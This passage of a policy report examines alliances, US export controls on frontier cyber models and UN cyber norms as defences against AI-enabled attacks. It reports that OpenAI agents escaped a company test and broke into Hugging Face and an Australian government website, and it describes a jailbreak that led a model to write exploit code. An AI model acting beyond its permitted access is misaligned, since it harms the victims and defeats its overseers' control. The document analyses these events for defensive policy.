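| Five Eyes | Useful intelligence | The agency that holds it | Warnings and guidance | Depends on how secret the source is |

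### How allies helped Albania

On 15 July 2022 Iranian state hackers attacked the government of Albania, a NATO member outside the EU. Albania shelters several thousand members of an exiled Iranian opposition group, which was about to hold a conference there. The government had closed most of its public counters that May and moved services online. When it took those services offline to contain the attack, people had few other ways to get documents.

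American investigators later found that the hackers had entered about 14 months earlier through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. A fix for the flaw had existed for two years. The hackers copied emails, moved through the network and then released a program that scrambled files. When Albania's defenders began to respond, they released another program that erased data. Microsoft estimated that the erasing program affected less than 10% of its customer's systems.

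The most useful help came from Microsoft's response team and the FBI, which investigated the attack and helped the government recover. The US military's Cyber Command also sent specialists to search Albanian networks for intruders. None of this help required Article 5, because Albania obtained it through its relationships with the United States and with Microsoft, whose software it used.

Albania publicly blamed Iran on 7 September, 54 days after the attack, and gave Iranian diplomats 24 hours to leave. The United States and Britain also blamed Iran. The next day, the North Atlantic Council expressed solidarity with Albania and acknowledged these statements, but did not make its own finding. On 9 September, the US Treasury sanctioned Iran's intelligence minister and his ministry, which was already under American sanctions. Around the same day, hackers attacked the Albanian police's border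 computer system, and Albania blamed Iran again.

Prime Minister Edi Rama later told Politico that he had considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it, and said he respected Albania's allies too much to tell them what to do. He may also have doubted that he would succeed. The attack had killed nobody, most of the data had survived, and NATO would have needed every member's agreement to treat it as an act of war by Iran. A refusal would have shown other attackers roughly how much damage they could do without triggering Article 5. A successful request might have risked a war without restoring Albania's servers.

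Albania's allies made recovery easier, but they do not seem to have deterred Iran. The group that claimed the July 2022 attack also claimed attacks on Albania's parliament in December 2023 and on the city of Tirana in June 2025. Iran might have launched worse attacks if Albania had been outside NATO, but there is no way to check this.

### Many small attacks at once

Automation makes NATO's threshold for an armed attack harder to apply. Suppose attackers lock the records of 400 hospitals across Europe for two days each. No single case resembles an armed attack. Under NATO's 2021 wording on cumulative attacks, the 400 cases together might amount to one, but only if they are connected. If forty unconnected gangs had downloaded the same tool, NATO would have no single enemy to respond to.

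A campaign of this size used to suggest a state or a large criminal organisation because it took so many skilled people, but that inference is becoming weaker. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per attempt in AISI's test, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000. Criminals cannot buy that model without its safeguards, but if cheaper models become as capable, a small gang could afford a campaign of this size.

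Criminals already cause damage on a national scale. In May 2021 the Conti gang encrypted the systems of Ireland's public health service, and hospitals went back to paper. The gang handed over a decryption tool within a week, but the health service did not finish restoring its servers until September. Ireland, which belongs to the EU but not to NATO, invoked neither the EU's solidarity clause nor its mutual defence clause. The mutual defence clause would have been a poor fit because the attackers were criminals.

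States can also use criminals as cover, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible. NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (July 2026) accused Russia of "leveraging its cyber ecosystem" against members and partners. The phrase seems to cover more than Russia's own intelligence officers. Accusing a state of using or tolerating criminals is easier than proving it ordered a particular attack.

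Identifying who was behind a cyberattack was slow even before AI agents became common. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, and operators in Germany lost remote contact with thousands of wind turbines. Western governments took about eleven weeks to blame Russia. Investigators often rely on an attacker's habits, such as working hours, favourite tools or coding mistakes. Agents can run at all hours and rewrite their tools for each victim, so these clues will probably become less reliable.

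An attacker's use of AI may leave other evidence. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check which account sent the requests, and may have payment records. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on rented machines, there may be no such records. Governments will sometimes identify an attacker quickly and sometimes never. Identifying the attacker is therefore a poor basis for deciding who gets help. Access to the EU's reserve depends instead on how serious the incident is, so Poland can ask for specialists before anyone knows who attacked.

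A harder problem is that mutual assistance, like insurance, depends on members not all needing help at once, and attacks on shared software hit many members together. During the PHP emergency, authorities in at least five European countries took websites offline. If attackers had broken in at the same rate, each country would have kept its specialists at home. If one hospital needs ten people for two weeks, forty hospitals would need 400 at the same time, and no European rapid response team is close to that size.

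Defensive AI could ease the shortage of specialists, because allies can run more copies of a model more easily than they can train more people. A shared agent could search forty hospitals' logs overnight and leave the risky decisions to people. But recovery would then depend on computing capacity and on access to the best models. Washington can deny that access even to allies, as Stanciuc reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026).

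### Networks that governments do not own

Alliances are agreements between governments, but companies own much of what they would have to defend. According to The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026), NATO acknowledged at its November cyber conference that it increasingly relies on commercial systems outside military control to communicate and move forces. Ellermann-Kingombe called for "realistically" rehearsing how to set priorities, share information and send extra support. The German Marshall Fund's *NATO Needs To Target Its Spending* adds that private operators struggle against well-funded state hackers.

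Before foreign specialists can work on a company's network, they need its permission, passwords, logs and someone who knows which machines must stay on. The company's lawyers may worry about patient data or about what a foreign agency will learn. Negotiating this during an attack could waste the first day, so governments and operators should sign agreements on access and data beforehand. Albania avoided part of this problem because Microsoft, which helped it respond to the attack, was also its supplier.

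NATO might also put military needs ahead of the hospital. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief (2025) says that the Pentagon has identified 18 commercial seaports, 70 civilian airfields and 40,000 miles of railway it needs to move forces. It argues that Europe has less agreement on which of its networks matter most. If a port and a hospital failed on the same day during a crisis with Russia, NATO planners would have strong reasons to help the port first. The EU's reserve covers hospitals as well as transport, so it looks like the better source of civilian help.

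### Deterrence or faster recovery

An alliance can deter attackers by threatening to punish them or by making attacks less likely to succeed. Threats of punishment may work against the worst attacks by states. Russia has repeatedly launched cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid and caused blackouts, but nobody has shown that it has caused a comparable blackout in a NATO country. Article 5 is a plausible reason. Russia may also have had less to gain, or be saving its access to NATO countries' grids for a war, so the lack of such blackouts is weak evidence that threats of punishment work.

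The record on attacks below NATO's threshold is discouraging. In July, the Council described Russia's cyber activity as "persistent", after years of similar condemnations. The EU first imposed sanctions over WannaCry and NotPetya in July 2020, three years after the attacks. Criminals have even less reason to fear NATO, since no ally will bomb a ransomware gang. They have more to fear from arrest and losing their servers, but they can avoid arrest by staying in a country that will not hand them over. Threats cannot deter an AI agent that breaks out of a company's test, although its developer could face penalties.

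Better defence and faster recovery do not require anyone to identify the attacker. If the Polish hospital can restore its records from a clean backup in a day, a gang is less likely to get a ransom and may choose another victim. This is a modest form of deterrence, and the benefit grows if hospitals in every member country can recover as quickly. Fast recovery won't stop a gang that has copied the records and threatens to publish them, or a state that wants to cause a day of chaos.

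An alliance is more likely to shorten the damage from most automated attacks than to prevent the attempts. NATO members could use part of their 1.5% guideline for hospital backups and recovery drills, since they have already promised to spend it on resilience. The EU could enlarge its reserve and test it against simultaneous attacks on ten countries. Neither step would require members to agree on what counts as an act of war.

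## Who controls access to the models defenders need?

At first the developers of frontier models decided who could use them for defence. Since June 2026 the US government has increasingly made that decision for them. An ally that wants an AI agent to search forty hospitals' logs overnight needs the developer's consent, and probably the US government's too. American officials mainly feared that China or Russia would misuse the models, but their restrictions also shut out Britain, the EU and the rest of the G7 group of large, wealthy democracies.

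### How trusted access works

Trusted access means giving a restricted model only to vetted users. Anthropic started the best-known programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

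Anthropic withheld the model because attackers and defenders both begin by asking it to find the flaws in a program. It had no safeguard precise enough to help defenders while refusing attackers, so it restricted who could use the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the partners added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A regional hospital would never qualify on reach, so it depends on its software suppliers getting access. Partners also had to meet security requirements, since anyone who broke into a poorly secured partner could use the model too. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that OpenAI was vetting researchers and companies in a similar way.

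If the Polish company that makes a hospital's records system got access, it could use the model to read the system's source code, examine compiled programs whose source code is missing, and attack a copy of the records server to see which flaws matter. Anthropic gave partners up to $100 million in free credits and set a later price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At that price, a scan using 20 million input tokens and one million output tokens would cost $625. Most software companies could afford that, though they would probably spend far more on people to check the model's findings and fix the flaws.

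In June Anthropic began offering one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with few safeguards, while the public got Fable 5, which came with classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, so a hospital technician who asks Fable 5 about a suspicious flaw may get an answer from a weaker model.

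A third option is to give defenders a model's results without direct access to the model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 would run inside security products. A customer submits its code and gets back a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot ask the model to write an exploit. OpenAI had announced a similar plan eleven days earlier in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). This arrangement is safer than direct access, but a list of flaws is still sensitive if the code contains free components that thousands of other organisations use.

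| Route | Who can use it | What a defender gets | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Selected organisations | The model with few safeguards | The developer or Washington |
| Public model | Almost anyone | General help, with much security work blocked | The developer or Washington |
| Security product | The product's customers | Lists of flaws, alerts and suggested patches | The product's maker, the developer or Washington |
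| Open-weight model | Anyone with suitable computers | A less capable model with removable safeguards | Nobody |

### From Glasswing to the June shutdown

Anthropic's April announcement named 12 organisations, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 unnamed organisations also got access, and AISI could test the model. Chatham House adds that Anthropic offered the EU access after talks, while OpenAI gave the European Commission its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. These offers served different purposes. Testing helps a government assess how dangerous a model is, but protecting patients also requires someone to use the model on hospital software.

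Anthropic widened access on 2 June by adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in healthcare, power and water. The new users included NATO and ENISA, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). On the same day, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), which invited developers to let US agencies examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" received them. The scheme was voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences for AI models.

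Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used export control law, a different power that restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. It directed Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The directive applied equally to allied defenders, such as Polish incident responders, and to adversaries, such as Russian intelligence officers. Because the shutdown covered all users, American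 hospitals also lost access.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could produce the same exploit code, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other researchers could repeat the test fairly easily. If the result is right, attackers could still get from other models whatever the directive denied them.

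Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at over 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

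The US lifted the controls with conditions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed. OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

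### Evian, Ankara and a secret list

The leaders of the G7 met at Evian in France three days after the shutdown. Several delegations raised the idea of access for "trusted partners" with American officials, mainly with Lutnick around the opening dinner. Diplomats told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. If Poland were a trusted partner, its government could decide that hospitals come first, whereas if the partners were companies, a hospital's protection would depend on which suppliers Washington approved.

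In early July, a Commission spokesperson said the EU still hoped to get Mythos through Glasswing and was using GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). This seems to conflict with the earlier report that ENISA already had access. The June shutdown may have interrupted that access, or the Commission may have been asking on behalf of more EU bodies. The spokesperson also said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", which suggests the Commission feared the US would ask for looser regulation in return for access.

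NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc wrote beforehand that the official programme would barely mention access to models, although European governments were frustrated by Washington's policy changes. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could have every capability their adversaries have, provided they moved first. Allies can't easily move first while they wait for Washington to approve access.

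Washington tightened its control after the summit. On 18 July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of partners, through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. In August, officials completed the framework the June order had called for and decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public could not learn which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the trusted partners included any foreign governments.

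Britain was among the first to test Mythos Preview, but even its access to new models narrowed in September. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, so American users were also losing a second check on new models.

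The administration dropped this request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which summarises a Telegraph report of 11 October. On 6 October, Anthropic had opened three levels of access, which included Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who pass its checks. British testers and vetted companies therefore had a clearer route to the models than in June. But American officials had granted, withdrawn and restored access without any agreement that an ally could cite.

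### Washington, Europe and the middle powers

Washington has a serious case for getting access first. Mythos found flaws in classified American systems within hours during a government test, Stanciuc reports. A foreign agency with the same model, or a spy inside that agency, might find those flaws before the Americans fixed them. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Unauthorised people have also reportedly gained access to restricted models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, which is evidence that vetting can fail.

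These arguments support a head start of a few weeks for the government whose secrets attackers most want, but not excluding people by nationality, because a thief can steal an American company's password as easily as a Polish company's. A senior official gave another reason for testing before Britain did: "Because they're American companies". That argument could justify a delay of any length.

European politicians concluded that they need models of their own. *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026) reports that after the June shutdown some lawmakers described American control as a "kill switch", and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Europe had to catch up on technology. In November the International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), an Estonian research institute, argued that European allies must be able to use advanced models in defence without the United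 States. It warned that American policy now puts speed ahead of principles NATO's members had shared. The institute was writing mainly about warfare, but a hospital has the same problem if its protection relies on a model that a foreign official can switch off.

It looks unrealistic for now for Europe to catch up completely. Chatham House thinks the next leap in cyber capability is unlikely to come from outside the United States or China. Even Domyn, an Italian company that has announced a European frontier model, built its supercomputer with the American chip maker Nvidia. Europe could still gain a lot from a model some months behind the leaders, provided it runs on European computers. Such a model could search logs and find familiar weaknesses, which is most of what a hospital needs against the attacks the NCSC has described.

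Chatham House sees two choices for middle powers. A country can align itself with the United States or China and offer companies public data, energy or special treatment in return for access. This may bring real benefits, but it does not guarantee access to the best model in a crisis. Alternatively, middle powers can pool what they know about threats and negotiate as a bloc. They would have leverage because AI companies want their trust as customers and want to avoid widespread disruption. Chatham House also suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as hosts for emergency back channels.

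That analysis came out nine days before the shutdown, when companies still seemed to be the ones to persuade. A bloc now has to persuade the US government too, and it has some influence there because the administration wants other countries to buy American AI. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly told the G7 that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. If he and others moved public contracts elsewhere, American companies would have a strong reason to lobby for dependable foreign access. Coordination looks like the better choice for most middle powers, but it will not give them a substitute for Mythos if the lobbying fails.

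### The companies' own request

More than 100 companies said in an open letter of 27 August, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, that defenders had "a limited window" before AI-enabled attacks became much more common. The companies asked governments to expand trusted access faster, pay for defence at essential services that cannot afford it, and impose costs on attackers, and they asked AI companies for funding, training and practical help. The letter also sensibly assigns cheaper models to broad coverage and frontier models to the hardest problems.

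Many of the letter's signers, including Google, Microsoft and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell what it recommends, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. Within a week, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Subsidies help poor hospitals and also make them customers who may later pay full price.

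SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) notes that banks and insurers also signed the letter. They lose money when attacks succeed, so their support is better evidence that the danger is real. The letter sets no spending amounts or deadlines for its signers. Its most useful suggestion is to measure progress by how many organisations are protected, how fast defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work. Governments that pay for access should insist on those measures.

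### Does restriction buy time?

Anthropic says that Glasswing gave defenders "a window of time" before similar models reached attackers. OpenAI, another American company, caught up in only about a month. On 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described GPT-5.5 as matching Mythos, and the two models had the same success rate on AISI's range The Last Ones. But OpenAI also restricted the version it had made for security work, so its progress did not give criminals an unguarded model.

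Chinese models are a better test. The Council on Foreign Relations cites estimates that the best are three to eight months behind the American ones, so one would match April's Mythos Preview between July and December. Anthropic predicted in June that many companies would have a comparable model within six to twelve months. In late November, more than seven months after Glasswing began, the NCSC was still describing attackers using cheap models and familiar methods. The restriction probably delayed ordinary criminals, although some may not have needed anything better. It's much harder to know whether it delayed foreign intelligence services, which would keep such a model secret.

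In Glasswing's first two months, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but repairs fell far behind. Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that as many defenders as possible should have these tools, even if some attackers get them too. He compares this with open-source software, where publishing the code exposes flaws but makes everyone safer in the long run. The case for wide access depends on how fast defenders patch. It suits a cloud company that can repair its own servers in a day better than a hospital that is slow to install updates.

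Some people think open-weight models make restriction pointless within months. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, from late June, says the capabilities worrying the Five Eyes were already "downloadable and impossible to recall". Its main example is GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that one leaderboard placed alongside GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the running cost. That leaderboard compares general ability, and a model can write good web pages without being able to take over a network. Axios also mentions Fugu Ultra, a Japanese system that switches between public models. Its maker claims it performs nearly as well as Mythos without the risk of export controls. But the system relies partly on American models, so Washington could weaken it by restricting several of them at once.

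The claim is roughly right about any single model, since models of similar strength will eventually be free to download. But the best models keep improving, as AISI's Zero Energy tests showed. An open-weight model as good as April's Mythos Preview would still be much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so restricting each new top model can give defenders another head start. Restricting access does little about the crude attacks that most hospitals face today.

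When head starts are this short, delays in access take away much of the time allies have to prepare. Suppose attackers will have an equivalent model in eight months, and the US government makes Polish defenders wait three months for access. The defenders lose three-eighths of their time to prepare. If attackers need only three months, the defenders lose all of it.

### What an access agreement would have to guarantee

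Allies would first need to agree on when they get access to a model. An agreement could let their testing institutes and incident response teams start using it when American agencies finish their 30 days, or earlier if the model is unusually good at finding flaws. The agreement would also have to name the organisations that qualify, including hospitals' software suppliers, and give their staff access regardless of nationality. Otherwise a Polish company might get the model but have to keep it from its Ukrainian engineers.

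Rules for withdrawing access matter just as much. Anthropic has proposed a way to score jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how hard the jailbreak is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would have scored very low on what it added to existing tools. An agreement could allow an immediate shutdown only above a certain score, and require written reasons and notice in other cases. Testers from at least two governments should do the scoring, because a developer tends to play down faults in its own product.

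The agreement should also reserve computing capacity for emergencies. When attackers hit several countries at once, American hospitals will want the same models on the same day as allies do, and an ally's right of access would be of little use without reserved capacity.

Privacy may be the hardest part. A Polish hospital that scans its network with an American model creates a list of its own weaknesses on an American company's servers. Stanciuc reports that US agencies, including the NSA, have tested Mythos for espionage as well as defence. Allies would want a promise that nobody will use their scans to spy on them, and that flaws in shared software will be reported to its makers. In return, Washington could reasonably ask them to guard their access, keep logs, report misuse and pass nothing on to third countries.

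A future administration could still override any of these promises by invoking national security. Allies should therefore keep an open-weight or European model ready and practise switching to it. They will first have to find out which of their systems depend on American models. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to look for every tool that calls a restricted model in the background, and a hospital may well find that its security software is one of these tools.

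## Could the United Nations host shared rules?

All members of the United Nations (UN), including the United States, China and Russia, have endorsed its rules for how states should behave in cyberspace. The UN also runs a directory of officials whom governments can contact after a cyberattack, and since 2026 it has had a permanent forum for cyber talks. No alliance covers as many countries. But the rules are voluntary, any member can block a decision in the forum, and the United States opposes UN governance of AI. The UN is a reasonable host for basic promises of restraint and for warnings between countries that have no better channel, but a poor one for detailed security standards or emergency help to a hospital.

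### The 11 norms of 2015

A norm of state behaviour is an agreed but non-binding expectation of what states should and should not do. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms for cyberspace. They touch on all four of the jobs that governments could do together:

| Job | What states should do under the norms |
|---|---|
| Common requirements | Protect their own critical infrastructure; keep supply chains secure |
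| Shared warnings | Encourage the reporting of flaws; exchange information about criminals and terrorists |
| Mutual assistance | Respond to requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack |
| Restraint | Leave critical infrastructure and response teams alone; not knowingly let attackers use their territory; respect human rights online; weigh all the evidence before blaming anyone |
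| All four | Cooperate to make digital technology more stable and secure |

The norm on critical infrastructure matters most to hospitals. Under it, a state should not conduct or support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or stops it from serving the public. A later expert group stressed in 2021 that this includes healthcare. However, the norm applies only to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", and governments disagree about what those obligations are. The word "intentionally" could also give states an excuse when an attack spreads further than planned, as NotPetya did.

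Under another norm, states should not "harm the information systems" of each other's response teams or use their own teams for attacks. Response teams need victims' trust, because victims are unlikely to send evidence to a team they suspect of spying. China's rule on reporting flaws is hard to reconcile with that need, because researchers have traced a route for the reports from its response team, CNCERT/CC, to an intelligence ministry.

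Under the norm on disclosure, states should "encourage responsible reporting of ICT vulnerabilities" and share information about remedies. ICT stands for information and communications technology, the UN's usual term for anything digital. The norm has no deadline and doesn't forbid an intelligence agency from keeping a flaw for its own use. The NSA could therefore argue that it complied when it kept the Windows flaw behind WannaCry, and China can say that its 48-hour rule encourages reporting.

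The experts wrote all this with human attackers in mind. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines the norms for lessons that could apply to future talks on military AI. The norms may be harder to apply to accidents at companies. A state should not "knowingly" let its territory be used for wrongful acts, but the US government presumably did not know that OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face. The 2021 experts partly addressed this problem by saying that a state warned of an attack from its territory should take reasonable steps to stop it. The victim's government therefore needs to know whom to warn.

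### A directory for emergencies

Confidence-building measures make misunderstandings less likely without requiring countries to give up weapons. UN members have agreed on eight for cyberspace. Most are modest steps, such as holding workshops, sharing national strategies and exchanging advice on protecting infrastructure. The most practical is a global directory of contact points, which opened in May 2024. Each country can name a diplomat and a technical expert, and UN staff regularly check that they answer. More than 100 countries have joined.

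An incident in Australia this year shows how the directory might help. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public data. Australia can telephone Washington through the Five Eyes. A country without such ties could look up the American technical contact, send the times and internet addresses of the intrusion, and ask for it to stop. Its diplomat could meanwhile ask the American diplomat whether the intrusion was deliberate. Once notified, the US government could no longer claim that it didn't know about the intrusion.

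The directory does not oblige anyone to give a useful answer by a certain time. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. At that rate, if an official took a day to reply, the agents would have taken about 3,500 further actions. The American contact would also have to identify the right company and find someone there who could switch the agents off. The directory would work much better if each government kept an emergency number for every frontier developer on its territory.

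### From expert groups to a permanent forum

Russia first brought cybersecurity to the UN in 1998. Six expert groups met between 2004 and 2021, and four of them agreed on a report. The 2013 group recognised that international law applies in cyberspace. The 2017 group failed to agree on a report, largely because its members disagreed about how the law on self-defence and armed conflict applies.

The General Assembly then set up two competing processes. The United States backed another small expert group, while Russia backed an open-ended working group that any UN member could join. Both endorsed the 2015 norms in 2021. A second working group began that year, continued after Russia invaded Ukraine, and ended in July 2025 with an agreement to create a single permanent body called the Global Mechanism. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes it as a "permanent, open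 and inclusive forum" for state-led discussions. The Mechanism holds a plenary meeting every year, and smaller thematic groups meet in between.

The Global Mechanism dealt with organisational matters in March 2026 and held its first full plenary from 20 to 24 July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* summarises the discussions. Delegations including France, Japan and Brazil warned that AI automates the search for flaws, speeds up attacks and lets less skilled people carry them out. On the second day, while threats were still on the agenda, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion.

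The plenary did not produce a rule on AI. Two thematic groups, due to meet in December, will handle the follow-up. Australia and Egypt lead the one on new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the one on helping countries build basic defences. This division is sensible, and having one Western and one non-Western country lead each group should make its advice harder to dismiss as Western.

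Delegates also asked the Global Mechanism not to duplicate the UN's separate talks on governing AI, which leave out military matters. As a result, neither forum might deal with an AI agent that escapes from a company's test and breaks into a foreign ministry. Cyber diplomats may see the incident as a matter of AI safety, while AI officials may see it as one of national security. The thematic group on new threats looks like the best place to settle who should handle such incidents, because its subject already includes technological change.

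### Two treaties against cybercrime

Unlike the norms, treaties bind the countries that ratify them. The UN Convention against Cybercrime began as a Russian proposal in 2019, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024. It requires countries to criminalise acts such as breaking into computers and damaging data, and to help each other collect electronic evidence. About 70 countries, including China, Russia and Britain, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, as did the EU. The United States and India did not. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The UN's treaty on organised crime also needed 40 ratifications, which took almost three years.

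An older treaty, the Budapest Convention, serves much of the same purpose. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in 2001, and about 80 countries now belong to the treaty, including the United States, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria. Its members run a network of police contacts available at all hours. If criminals rent a server abroad to attack a hospital, investigators can ask a contact there to have the server's data preserved before the criminals delete it. Russia and China have never joined. Russia objects in particular to a clause that lets foreign investigators obtain some data without asking the government of the country where it is stored, if a person entitled to disclose the data consents.

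Human-rights groups and many technology companies oppose the UN convention because it goes well beyond hacking. Governments can use it to request electronic evidence about any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country that punishes insults to its president with five years in prison could ask another member for a critic's private messages. The other member may refuse if it believes the request is political, but a friendly government might comply. Security researchers worry that looking for flaws can be mistaken for breaking in. The convention acknowledges the value of their work but leaves their protection to national law.

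| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 2001 | 2025 |
| Support | About 80 members | About 70 signatories at the ceremony |
| United States | Member | Did not sign in Hanoi |
| China and Russia | Outside | Signed |
| Main objection | Cross-border access to data weakens sovereignty | Broad evidence powers could help governments pursue critics |

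The UN convention could fill a gap if Chinese or Russian police used it to help foreign hospitals, but it can't make them willing to help. Neither treaty deals well with AI agents that act without being asked, because the main offences require intent. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, said OpenAI's agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". A prosecutor would have to find a person who intended those actions.

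### The scientific panel, the Geneva dialogue and the ITU

Bengio co-chairs the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel assesses evidence and cannot write rules. Its brief on AI agents described the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). This was useful because rival governments are more likely to accept an account of an accident from scientists of many nationalities than from the company or country responsible.

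The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart to the panel. It opened in New York in September 2025 with a debate on AI's social, economic and scientific effects, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. It met in Geneva in July 2026. Every member state can take part, but the dialogue produces summaries rather than binding decisions. It could help countries agree on what counts as an AI incident, but because it normally meets once a year, it would be a poor place to send a warning about one.

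The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, writes technical standards but is also a political forum. In 2012 its members met in Dubai to revise a telecommunications treaty. China, Russia and 87 other countries signed the result, but 55 did not, including the United States and Britain, which feared it would give governments more control over the internet. The ITU is good at bringing poorer countries into talks they would otherwise miss, but the United States would probably have the same fear about an ITU rule on AI security.

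### The Security Council meets the AI companies

The Security Council is the only UN body that can order states to act on a threat to peace. Britain organised the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States organised the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026 France, which held the presidency that month, convened the first meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

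The guests agreed with one another more than the governments did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for common ways to measure models' capabilities, fast reporting of AI incidents, and secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities among governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. Bengio also wanted a common definition of an incident. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to verify what frontier models can do. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports these proposals. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, because comparable American models had more restrictions.

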